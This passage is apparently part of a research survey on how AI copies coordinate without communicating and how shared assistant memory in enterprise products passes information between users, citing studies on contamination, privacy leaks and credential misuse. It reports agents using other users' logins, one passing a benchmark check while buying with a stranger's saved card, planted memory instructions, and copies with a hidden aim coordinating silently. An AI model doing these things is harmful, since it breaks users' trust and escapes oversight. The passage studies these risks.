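Much of the matching is habit, since copies agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to. But the models also adjusted to the task. They chose 1 about 6% of the time when free to name any positive number, and 79% of the time when they had to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised the matching rate by less than two percentage points.

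An agreement rate of 72% between pairs implies wide agreement in a large population. If a share p of the copies gives the most common answer to a question, two copies both give it with probability p², and 72% agreement puts p between 0.83 and 0.85. About 840,000 of a million copies would therefore choose the same answer without any contact. That is enough for an outcome that needs most of the copies, but the chance that five particular copies all choose that answer is 0.84⁵, or about 42%.

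Naming a city is very different from acting in the world, where nobody poses the question and each instance is in the middle of a different conversation. Ballestero and colleagues tested a mild version of this difference by telling each copy to play a person with a particular age, job and education, and agreement fell. Personal memories would presumably also reduce agreement, perhaps by more, since they contain much more about the user than the five facts in each persona.

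Models also do worse when the obvious choice depends on culture. Aharon and colleagues gave a mixture of seven models two sets of multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. When trying to pick matching answers, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, which doesn't help models match when their lists are in different orders. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people brought them up to the human level or above it. A one-sentence instruction given to every copy can apparently make up for much of their inability to communicate.

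### Copies that must do different things

In the last row of the table, people did better than the models. Two copies that get the same input and use no randomness always give the same answer, so they win every game that rewards matching and lose every game that rewards differing. To divide up a task, they need randomness or different inputs. Telling the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random added some randomness, and copies then agreed only 12% of the time.

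Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied the same weakness in a task that resembles ordinary computer work. Nine agents each have one job left to finish and one chance to send it to a server. Server A can handle six jobs and server B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the group completes

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

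jobs. Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, the most possible, while nine requests to A complete only six. The agents couldn't communicate, and all of them saw the same correct record showing that A was working again after a failure.

Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A. Each agent used the evidence sensibly, but B stood idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B. The researchers tried telling agents in two of the models that nine of them were waiting, but this didn't solve the problem.

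The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's input, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Across all groups, the two arrangements used the same set of inputs.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
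| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it two thirds of the time otherwise. Its copies had evidently arrived at much the same rule independently, so different numbers spread them across the servers. If they all received the same number, the rule could send most of a group to B, which had room for two. How well the remedy works depends on the model. Haiku did not use the numbers, and Luna's small gain could be due to chance.

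These results suggest that separate memories make it harder for copies to match but could, in principle, help them spread out, because each instance gets a different input. However, the copies would have to spread out without knowing one another's choices. If each agent chooses independently and all use the best possible odds, the group averages 7.40 jobs and can't guarantee eight. An assistant also can't learn from a random number which committee member has gone on vacation, so the number is little use for steering particular people.

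A shared record doesn't automatically solve the problem of dividing work either. In another experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, groups of 16 copies of Luna could see how many requests each server had received and completed in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 copies first went to server A, the ten that A turned away all switched to server B, and the eight that B turned away all went back to A. The groups finished sooner when the researchers hid the counts.

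### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The nine agents had interchangeable jobs, but real users have different needs. What one person's assistant should do may depend on something another person has told only their own assistant. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much this matters in 77 scenarios, run on up to five models, in which several users competed for something scarce. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another.

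The largest differences came in a task where 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. The score was the value of the work finished by morning, as a percentage of the best possible. Claude Opus 5 scored 64% as a coordinator, 30% as a team with messaging and 7% as a silent team. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32%, 12% and 2%, respectively.

Suppose Nadia needs 40 test runs for a product launch review on Monday, while Rosa's job would use 90 million of the 100 million tokens in the budget but could easily wait until Friday. A coordinator would have both facts. In a team whose agents don't communicate, all of them can see Rosa's job on a dashboard and any of them could cancel it, but only Rosa's agent has been told that it can wait. That agent has no information about what the others would lose if the job goes ahead.

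Besides missing facts, messaging teams had a problem with inactive agents. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted on the jobs fell from 66% to 10%. With an added lead agent told to rank the work by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator. This comparison somewhat favors the lead, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

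A rule given in advance could also provide much of the coordination. In another task, four users each wanted a software change merged before a release, but there wasn't enough time to test all four. Averaged over three scenarios, messaging teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams rose to about 96% and Sonnet 5 teams to about 83%. When they also told the agents to drop the last change on the list, Sonnet 5 teams rose to 98% but Opus 5 teams fell back to 81%. These figures come from about five runs per scenario, and the agents could still message one another, so they don't show what a rule could achieve without messages.

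The third task was set in a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Silent teams did as well as messaging teams or better with four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded for 81% of urgent patients, compared with 69.5% for messaging teams. The silent agents couldn't send messages, but they shared a calendar and could all read and write notes on patients' charts, so they still had a shared record.

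In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient came from several calls. For example, a man on the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test and says it isn't urgent. Later his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic, so he needs the test today. In these scenarios, Opus 5's messaging teams succeeded 70% of the time and its coordinator 85%. For 80% of the patients the teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Across all the clinic scenarios, the messaging teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when they got stricter standing instructions, including one to look through today's routine bookings before turning anyone away. The coordinator, which didn't get the new instructions, succeeded 84.3% of the time.

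The remaining task most resembles consumer memory, because each agent could read only its own user's notes, while the coordinator could read everyone's. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a budget of $92. One has celiac disease, and his notes include a request to get him two cheap gluten-free side dishes and spend the money on the others. Across 25 such scenarios, the coordinator honored the key request about twice as often as messaging teams, and silent teams rarely honored it.

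Agents often ordered before reading relevant messages. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the request was in its input when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. As on Moltbook, a message had little effect if the recipient didn't take it in. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% with no changes.

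Separate contexts are therefore a handicap when a good decision depends on facts from other people's conversations, but much less of one when a shared workspace holds those facts or a rule settles the matter in advance. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI systems that seek influence, because Paliskara and colleagues measured ordinary service to users. Their agents worked for people whose wishes conflicted, whereas copies with one hidden aim would have no such conflict and might cooperate better. But even the silent agents shared a dashboard, a calendar or an order form, while two strangers' chat assistants normally have no such shared workspace.

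## How organizations share assistant memory

Unlike strangers, colleagues often share a workspace, and AI companies now sell assistants built around it. People tend to call all of these products enterprise memory, but the products differ in what they share between users. One employee may have a memory that only their own sessions can use, while another shares an assistant and all its notes with the whole department. Most of these products use one of four arrangements.

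| Arrangement | Who writes | Who reads | Who can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal memory in a company account | The assistant, from one employee's chats and connected apps | That employee's sessions | That employee; administrators can usually switch the feature off |
| Shared project | Members, through files, instructions and often chats | Members' sessions in the project | Members with permission to edit |
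| Company search | Anyone who writes a company email, message or document | Any employee's sessions, within what that employee may open | Whoever can edit the original record |
| Team agent | The agent, from its work with several people | The agent, whoever is asking | Depends on the product |

Google's help page *Configure personalization and memory* gives the example of a user who tells Gemini Enterprise, the version of Gemini for companies, to remember that Roberto Moreno should review all new proposals for Project Walby. Who else benefits from that note depends on where the software stores it.

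### A personal memory at work

Gemini Enterprise puts the note in the employee's personal Memory, which also draws on their past conversations and any mail, calendar and documents they connect. Employees can review and delete what they have saved. Memory is on by default, but an administrator can turn it off for the whole organization.

Reynar (2026) points out in *Google's company memory is personal* that the Walby note records a decision about how a team works, but only one person's Gemini has it. If Roberto hands the job to somebody else, the person who saved the note and anyone who saved a copy must each remember to change it. Reynar's company sells a competing shared memory, so he has an interest in stressing this gap, but Google's own description of the feature supports him.

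According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, memories in ChatGPT Business belong to one account, and an employee cannot pass them to a colleague, even in the same workspace (OpenAI's term for a customer organization's part of ChatGPT). If the workspace owner turns memory off, ChatGPT deletes the members' saved memories.

Memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, appears to be personal too. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) says this memory follows the same security and compliance policies as an employee's mailbox data. Before Copilot saves anything, other software removes text that looks like planted instructions. When Copilot makes an explicit memory, a further check compares this action with what the user wanted. These checks address planted "trusted source" notes like those Microsoft's researchers found on company websites.

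### Projects that several people fill

A shared ChatGPT project pools more, since its members work from the same files, instructions and conversation history, according to OpenAI's *Using projects in ChatGPT* (2026). If one member adds the Walby rule to the project's instructions, ChatGPT can apply it for all of them. It can also pick up the rule from a member's chat, even if nobody meant to record it for the group. OpenAI's *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* suggests using these projects to support a customer account or produce monthly reports.

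The creator of a shared ChatGPT project can invite others by email or link and give them either chat or edit access, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches shared projects for ChatGPT Business*. Presumably only people with edit access can change the shared files and instructions. But anyone who can chat can add to the history that ChatGPT uses to answer other members.

In *Business Shared Projects should support Work Mode, Shared Memory*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer who uses ChatGPT to run a pickleball company complains that shared projects must use project-only memory and lose the file library. The customer wanted to collaborate without giving up features. But project-only memory also keeps colleagues' chats from drawing on anything else that ChatGPT has stored about the person who shared the project.

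Gemini Enterprise also has a feature called Projects, which Reynar describes as a knowledge base that a team builds by hand. Members link files from Google Drive or Microsoft's SharePoint, upload documents and write notes. Linked files update when the originals change. The Walby decision is included only if somebody writes it down, so this kind of project is less likely to collect stray remarks but more likely to miss decisions the team made in passing.

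### Searching what the company has written

Google announced Workspace Intelligence on April 22, 2026. It searches an organization's Gmail, Chat, Drive and documents, and it connects to outside services such as Salesforce, which keeps sales records. Google calls the result a knowledge graph, a map of how people, projects and files relate. Glean sells a similar product that takes account of permissions. Glean's annual recurring revenue recently passed $300 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*.

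When an employee asks who reviews the proposals, company search looks through the records that employee is allowed to open, so the assistant doesn't need a note about Walby. Two colleagues can ask the same question and get different answers if only one of them belonged to the chat where the team chose Roberto. Reynar adds that the search may turn up an older thread that names a different reviewer, with nothing in either thread to show which decision still holds.

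An organization's records can become pooled state even if its assistant can only read them, because the employees who write them increasingly do so with assistants. If Gemini drafts a memo for one person, who then files it in a shared folder, a colleague's Gemini can find the memo months later. Text from one employee's session has then reached another's, although neither employee's memory feature was involved. The folder's permissions still limit who can read the memo, but they don't distinguish between a person's own words and an assistant's.

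### One agent for a whole team

A team agent keeps notes about a place or a task instead of a person. Anthropic's version is Claude Tag, which works in Slack, a workplace chat service divided into channels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced it in June as a beta for Team and Enterprise customers. Anyone in a channel can give Claude a task by typing "@Claude", and colleagues can redirect the work by replying in the same thread.

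Suppose someone in a Walby channel tells Claude that Roberto reviews the proposals. Claude can save this in the channel's notes and use it when a different colleague asks for help the next day. It also saves some facts without being asked, such as decisions made in the channel. According to Anthropic's documentation, anyone in the channel can ask to see the notes, correct them or have Claude forget them. An owner of the company's Claude account can edit or delete the underlying files. One-to-one direct messages have separate notes.

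Anthropic describes this as one Claude that interacts with everyone in the channel, but several instances do the work. Anthropic says that each thread has its own session and temporary computer, and that sessions don't share their state directly. The instances behave like one colleague because they can all look up the channel's notes, its message history and the transcripts of earlier sessions.

Claude also keeps workspace notes on matters that concern the whole company, such as a standard format for reports. It reads these notes in every channel but can add to them only from public ones, so information can move through them from public channels to private ones but not back. However, if a public channel becomes private, workspace notes that Claude saved there earlier remain in use until an owner deletes them.

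At launch, Anthropic said that a Claude set up for sales would not pass memories to one set up for engineering. Channel notes still work that way. But under the rules for workspace notes, one that Claude saves in a public sales channel would apparently reach engineers in the same Slack workspace.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is workspace agents. A team builds an agent for a recurring job, and colleagues use it in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's accounting team, for example, built one that prepares parts of the month-end accounts. OpenAI launched workspace agents as a research preview in April 2026 (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*), and they have since become generally available to business and education customers.

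According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), a workspace agent has a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and nothing passes between the ChatGPT and Slack memories. Employees who use the same agent therefore share its memory within a Slack channel but not in ChatGPT.

In ChatGPT, a correction saved to a workspace agent's memory would help only the person who made it. This complicates OpenAI's statement that memory and corrections in conversation make the agents better as teams use them. To fix the agent for everyone, somebody would have to change its instructions or files. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, only the agent's owner and colleagues with editing rights can do this, while other users can only chat with the agent and view its configuration.

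#### Whose permissions count

In company search, the assistant can read only what the person asking is allowed to read. A team agent usually has its own permissions, which apply no matter who is asking. Claude acts in a channel through service accounts that an administrator has set up, so everyone there has the same access through Claude, regardless of what they could open themselves. OpenAI requires shared connections for agents in Slack because Slack can't pause a task to sign in each person who gives the agent an instruction. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, warns customers in its help page *Custom Agents security features* that people may get information through an agent that they couldn't access directly.

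A team agent can share access to accounts as well as memory. An employee who moves to a new channel may be able to use both the notes Claude has built up there and the accounts Claude can open. Administrators can limit this by giving the agent less access, but that also makes it less useful to people who already had permission.

#### Many agents with one memory

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, uses a different design in Team Memory, which it released as a beta in August 2026. Instead of giving a team one agent, it connects the team's agents to a common store. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, lists what the store can hold:

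- preferences, facts and decisions from chats
- procedures drawn from finished work, which the team reviews before sharing
- linked pages made from documents
- a map of a program's code

Each agent gets only what it needs for its job. A research agent might receive market studies, while a programming agent receives the code map. An item can be private, open to the team, restricted to certain users, roles or agents, or assigned to a single agent. New items are private by default, so the Walby rule would reach other people's agents only after someone chose to share it. Tencent's documents cover versions and ownership, but Kerner found no procedure in them for correcting a fact that other agents have already used.

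Companies that build their own agents on a provider's platform also have to decide how widely to share each agent's memory. Mint Security lists memory stores among the things to check when auditing agents built on Claude. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to divide agent memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, whichever fits the work, and warns against sharing it by default.

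#### What is common and what is still on trial

Personal memory and shared projects are now ordinary features of paid assistants, and company search is an established business. Team agents are newer: OpenAI's are out of preview, but Claude Tag and Team Memory both launched as betas in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported at launch that its internal version of Claude Tag created 65% of its product team's code, but such heavy use by the product's maker may be a poor guide to how much customers use it.

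A feature can also be widely available without many companies using it. Kerner cites a June 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat in which only 25% of enterprises had a governed way of giving agents a shared model of their business data.

### A memory passed from one user to another

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system, built at the consulting firm Accenture, that combines personal notes, shared notes and changing permissions. The system is useful to study in detail because the paper includes its rules for reading and writing notes, which companies seldom publish for their products.

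The system records which users may use which agents, and which agents may use which resources, such as databases and forecasting tools. Administrators can change either set of permissions at any time.

After an agent finishes a piece of work for a user, a language model turns the exchange into notes for a private tier, which only that user's sessions can read, and a shared tier. Its instructions are to put whatever would help that user in the private notes and knowledge that would help anybody, without personal details, in the shared notes. Every note has a permanent label showing when the system made it, for which user, with which agents and from which resources.

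The label decides who can read the note later. When user u puts a question to agent a at time t, a note m is available only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". A(m) is the set of agents that helped make the note, and A(u, t) is the set the user may use now. R(m) is the set of resources that went into the note, and R(a, t) is the set the answering agent may use now. If the note is private, it must also belong to u.

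One of the paper's test companies has a market researcher, who may use only the market agent, and a strategy director, who may use all four agents. If the finance agent makes a shared note using the financial forecasting tool, the director can get the note through the finance agent, but the researcher can't get it at all. The director can't get it through the market agent if that agent has no access to the forecasting tool.

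The system checks permissions whenever someone asks a question, so permission changes also apply to old notes. If the company lets the researcher use the finance agent in May, the researcher can immediately read a shared note from March. If the company withdraws the permission in June, the note disappears from the researcher's sessions. The check can't undo anything the researcher learned in May, and it relies on accurate labels. The paper defines R(m) as the resources an agent accessed while creating a note, so a new note based on an old one could get a less restrictive label than its contents require.

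#### From question 10 to question 15

Rezazadeh and colleagues give an example of a note passing between two users. They tested the system with five simulated employees, who asked 2,556 questions about 609 news articles. Each of them could use all six agents.

In question 10, user 2 asked which person, once considered the trustworthy face of the cryptocurrency industry, was facing a criminal trial. The answer was Sam Bankman-Fried, the former head of the exchange FTX. The system saved his name and a short description in a shared note headed "Who is facing a criminal trial related to cryptocurrency fraud?"

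Soon afterward, in question 15, user 3 asked who was connected with FTX and accused of using customers' money for a buyout. The software compared the question's meaning with the notes' headings and found the note from user 2's session. The agent could then answer from that note without searching the articles again.

Besides the name, the note gave user 3 a description that mostly repeats the wording of user 2's question, including the phrase about the trustworthy face of the industry. This did no harm here, since the wording came from press reports. But it shows that a shared note can carry one person's framing of a subject into another person's session, even after the system has removed personal details. If a colleague had asked why Roberto was so slow to review Walby proposals, a note from that session might have passed on the complaint as well as his name.

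#### What sharing saved

The main benefit of sharing memories was less repeated work. When half of the questions were common to all five users, sharing cut searches and other calls to outside resources by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy averaged above 90% with sharing and was only slightly lower without it.

In another test, Rezazadeh and colleagues granted permissions step by step and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and fell with the permissions, and users reached only the agents and resources that the map allowed at the time. The researchers caution that the language models handling parts of the process may still break a policy. The tests involved only four or five users at a time, far fewer than in a large company.

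*AIM*, a design from Microsoft (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), takes a simpler approach to permissions. A language model labels each memory as private or public, and the search software then hides each person's private memories from everyone else. On a test set with 93 simulated users, the model chose the right label 96% of the time. At that rate, it would mislabel about 40 of every 1,000 memories, either hiding something useful or exposing something personal.

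Under Microsoft's two labels, only the user who created a public memory can change or delete it, while Claude Tag lets anyone in a channel do so. If the Walby rule were in AIM, a careless colleague couldn't overwrite it, but nobody could fix it after its author left the company unless an administrator had separate powers. Claude Tag's rule makes both repairs and unwanted changes easier.

### Where the sharing stops

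All of these products are meant to keep each customer's memory separate. Microsoft separates Copilot's memories by tenant, or customer organization, and Claude Tag also separates a company's different Slack workspaces. Claude can't post from one channel into another that the company shares with an outside organization. When OpenAI launched project sharing in ChatGPT, business customers could share projects only within their own workspace. A tenant can be a five-person firm or an employer of many thousands, so the number of people within one boundary varies widely.

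An employee who joins a ChatGPT Business workspace can merge a personal account into it, which moves all of that account's conversations and memories to the workspace. OpenAI warns that the merge is irreversible. The memories stay tied to the employee's account, so colleagues don't gain access to them, but deleting the workspace would delete the memories.

Training a model on tenants' data could also carry information from one tenant to another through the weights. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on conversations or memories from ChatGPT Business, and it makes the same commitment to Enterprise and Edu customers in its security overview. Customers can presumably opt in to training. The default prevents information from passing between them through ratings, as it can between consumers.

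Tenant separation and the training rule do not give each customer a different model. If the model picked up a bias from consumers' ratings, two rival law firms would both get that bias, even if neither had contributed any conversations to the model's training.

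## What passes between users through a shared memory

A hospital analyst asks a shared assistant to count last year's patients, meaning the last calendar year, and gets the right answer, 0. A colleague makes the same request but adds that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant correctly answers 2 and saves the exchange. When a third analyst repeats the original request, the assistant finds the saved exchange, counts the past 12 months and answers 2, which is wrong. It doesn't mention that it used a colleague's definition.

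*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain cross-user contamination, in which an assistant wrongly applies information that was valid for one user to another through shared state. Nobody in the example did anything wrong. The second analyst's definition suited her own work, and a separate memory for each user would have kept it from affecting anyone else's.

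### The effect of one saved entry

A shared assistant of this kind writes to its memory after each exchange, reads back what looks relevant to the next request, and then answers. To isolate the effect of a single entry, Yang and colleagues ran the same later request twice:

answer without the entry = f(x, R(S, x))

answer with the entry = f(x, R(S⁺, x))

Here x is the request, S is the memory's content, and S⁺ is S plus one entry from an earlier user. R is the software that selects entries, and f is the model. Only that entry changes, so if a right answer becomes wrong, the entry is very probably the cause.

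The researchers made this comparison with two systems, both running on GPT-4o. One writes short programs to answer questions about hospital records, and they tested it on two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other is an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace, where each session has access to everyone's full request history.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions for these systems, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. One user wanted microbiology cultures to count as lab tests. Another wanted hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed a number got "nonzero" instead of 1. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks and ran every pair three times. The researchers also tested a way of cleaning entries before storage.

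| Shared memory | Conventions | Later runs contaminated | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 11 | 59.6% | 41% |
| Hospital records, eICU | 14 | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 9 | 57.4% | 6% |

The rates before cleaning measure how readily GPT-4o misapplies an entry in its input, not how often colleagues would mislead one another in practice. Yang and colleagues built the pairs to be vulnerable, choosing later tasks that resembled the convention and keeping only those that the agent got right without it. The hospital memory held five entries during the test, and the software put four of them into each input, so the agent was almost certain to see the new one. In a company's memory with thousands of entries, the software would retrieve it less often. If it retrieved the entry for one relevant question in 20, a contamination rate of 60% would mean errors in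 only 3% of relevant questions.

Some of the Slack results may not be errors. In one case, the assistant learned from a coworker that the general channel "in our workspace" is only for official announcements. It then posted a colleague's survey in another channel, which halved the survey's audience, and the study counted this as contamination. If the rule were real, a careful human assistant would have done the same. A note like this doesn't show whether the coworker was stating company policy or a personal habit, and a shared memory has to handle both.

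Contamination can also be hard to notice. In the eICU data, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. In MIMIC-III the share was 59%, and in the remaining cases the agent produced no answer. A user who gets no answer knows to try again, but a user who gets a plausible but wrong patient count may put it in a report.

### Cleaning entries before storage

In the cleaning step, GPT-4o rewrote each exchange before it entered the shared memory. Its instructions were to keep the task and the facts, and to remove personal preferences, local definitions and habits of work. If it couldn't separate the two safely, it was to save nothing.

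Cleaning worked well in Slack, where the memory consisted of conversation. But an entry in the hospital memory also contained the program that had answered the question. Cleaning could delete the words "past 12 months" from the question and leave a program that still counted back 12 months. The agent used old programs as templates, so it copied the 12-month convention into new ones.

The problem was worse in MIMIC-III, apparently because new programs for it are harder to write. Its data are spread over 17 tables, and more than half of the queries combine at least three of them, so the agent copied old code more often. Cleaning reduced contamination from conventions about how to do the work only from 44% to 41% in MIMIC-III. Such a convention can shape the whole program, whereas conventions about rounding or dates are usually contained in one line, which a better cleaner might find.

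In one of the study's examples, the shared memory passed on an ordinary bug as well as a convention. A user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between the first and last readings, and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote a program that subtracted the lowest of all the readings from the highest. Cleaning removed the remark about size but kept the program, and a later user who asked the same question got 26 instead of −1. The program seems to have been wrong for the first user too, since the size of a change of −1 is 1, not 26.

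Yang and colleagues suggest recording which user, task and scope each entry came from, and checking an entry again before using it for someone else. They didn't test either measure.

### Naming the owner

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested a simple version of this idea using logins, which have a definite owner. Their setting was AppWorld, a simulated set of apps whose fictional users have accounts that an agent can enter and change. They split the risk into three parts:

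chance of harm = chance that someone else's login reaches the input × chance that the agent then uses it × chance that this changes the other person's account

Other users' logins often reached the model's input, but the models rarely used them. The researchers put 763 past logins from 99 users into one shared memory and had the software retrieve five notes per task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, those notes included another user's login. Over 60 tasks, DeepSeek Flash never used another person's login when the notes described past sessions, and did so three times when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't do so in any of 30 tasks with the second kind of note. Counting only what reached the input would have greatly overstated the danger of this memory.

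So and colleagues then built a harder test, in which the memory lacked the user's login for one app but contained someone else's, worded as if it were the user's. Seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. Adding the user's own login beside the wrong one almost ended the misuse, which fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet 5.

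Naming the owner in the note also reduced misuse, which fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs when notes began "Earlier session for Norman" instead of "Earlier session". The position of the name mattered for some models. A tag at the end of the line cut misuse from 28 runs to 0 for Grok 4.7 but only from 31 to 28 for Sonnet 5. With an added instruction to use only the current user's logins, misuse still occurred in 25 of Sonnet 5's runs.

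When the notes wrongly labeled the current user as the owner of somebody else's login, misuse returned in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the model and the wording. The software therefore has to take the owner's name from the sign-in. In a related test, a language model correctly identified the owners of 69% of unlabeled notes, but of none where the username was a phone number.

Notes that named an owner also had a drawback. When the memory held only correct logins, models completed three to five fewer of 35 tasks with these notes. The narrative format may explain this more than the names do, because agents also double-checked passwords more often when narrative notes named nobody.

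Ordinary success tests can miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one of those runs, it bought the correct earbuds with someone else's saved card.

Software can also enforce ownership without relying on the model's judgment. Lin and colleagues describe experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which a shared memory returned other users' entries. Separate stores, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each stopped this. Rules this strict suit passwords, but applying them to everything would turn the shared memory back into separate memories.

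### Private facts and newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might handle shared notes better. In the studies of logins, 2026 models mostly ignored other people's logins when they had a better option, which gives some reason to think so. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can keep information from people who shouldn't have it, which is a different ability.

*GateMem* (2026) contains 91 long simulated histories set in clinics, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 test questions. Some questions come from people entitled to the answer and others from people who aren't. The rest concern facts that someone told the assistant to forget. The table shows results for GPT-5.4, then DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the whole history in each model's input.

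| Setting | Useful answers | Access violations | Failures to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91.4%, 87.1% | 10.4%, 10.9% | 2.3%, 9.0% |
| Office | 89.6%, 90.3% | 33.9%, 19.3% | 4.5%, 6.8% |
| Education | 85.6%, 85.6% | 12.8%, 7.8% | 7.8%, 10.0% |
| Household | 73.4%, 85.3% | 16.8%, 17.9% | 11.4%, 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 had the most trouble in the office setting. When the software searched the memory instead and supplied the access rules with the results, GPT-5.4's violation rate there fell to 19.9%, but its rate of useful answers also fell, to 76.0%. The questions are harder than everyday ones because many are designed to get around the rules. For example, a relative might ask which of two medical charts belongs to a patient, so that any direct answer reveals something. The violation rates also include answers that leaked nothing but should have been refusals or partial answers.

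*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies leaks that happen when everyone is cooperating. In each of its 265 scenarios, a team must make a decision, such as scheduling an event or discharging a patient, and each fact is labeled with whether the decision needs it and who may see it. For example, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

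The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. With one agent per user and no memory, Fable 5.1 exposed 10.2% of the restricted facts to the wrong person and Astra 13.1%. A fact counted as exposed if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, memory made the agents more useful but the leaks worse. Each agent had private notes and could also read and write a shared store. With memory, the agents gathered 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of the facts they needed, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. But exposure to the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. The agents sent one another fewer messages and left more in the store, where other people's agents could read it. As with the 84.7% in the login study, a fact counts as exposed once it is within a wrong user's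 reach, even if nobody reads it.

Models were good at leaving out plainly irrelevant facts. When a single agent running on Sol saw everything, it passed on only 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task. But it passed on 35.7% of the private details attached to something useful, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but weren't. Contamination may result from a similar weakness, because a colleague's definition of "last year" looks relevant to a question about last year.

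Neither benchmark repeats the experiment with the 34 conventions, so neither shows how often a 2026 model would carry such a convention from one user to another. Memory in *PiSAs* also lasted for only one task, so an early leak couldn't affect later work.

### What users gain from one another

The agents in *Worse Together* did badly when they lacked facts that only other people's agents had. Users can also lack experience that a colleague's assistant has gained, such as how to get through a confusing website.

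*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a memory that pools users' experience of doing tasks but keeps their preferences separate. A shared entry describes how to do a task and which preferences to look up, and the assistant takes those preferences from the current user's own notes. For example, two programmers could share a procedure for writing a type of function while each kept their own rule for naming it.

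Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with an otherwise similar memory that used only the current user's experience, testing four models on three benchmarks. Sharing raised the success rate for steps in web tasks by 2.35 to 4.10 points and for personalized services, such as food delivery, by 1.25 to 2.46 points. Coding scores rose by 0.16 to 2.91 points. These gains are fairly small, but every model improved on every benchmark by these measures.

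Sharing helped less when the user's own assistant already had relevant experience. In the web tasks, with one of the models, it added 4.10 points when users had no experience of their own with the site, 1.30 points when they had it for about half of the tasks, and nothing when they had it for nearly all of them.

The advantage of sharing also depended on the quality of the experience. The first web results used demonstrations by people. When records of a model's own attempts, including failed ones, replaced these demonstrations, ShareMem's success rate fell from 46.6% to 40.7%, while the unshared memory's fell only from 41.9% to 40.4%. This cut the advantage of sharing from 4.7 percentage points to 0.3. Sharing gave users experience with exactly the site they needed, so the quality of the records had a larger effect on their results.

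Another version of the memory also let assistants see other users' preferences, labeled with their owners and marked as weak hints. Assistants still misused some of them. Among failed tasks where these preferences were visible, the researchers confirmed misuse in 3.45% for personalized services and 3.38% for coding. Their standard was strict, so the true rates may be higher. One model, Gemma 4, reached 10.7% in coding. Owner labels seem less reliable for preferences than for logins, perhaps because an assistant can more easily mistake a colleague's naming rule for good advice than a colleague's password for the user's own.

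#### Four scopes instead of one

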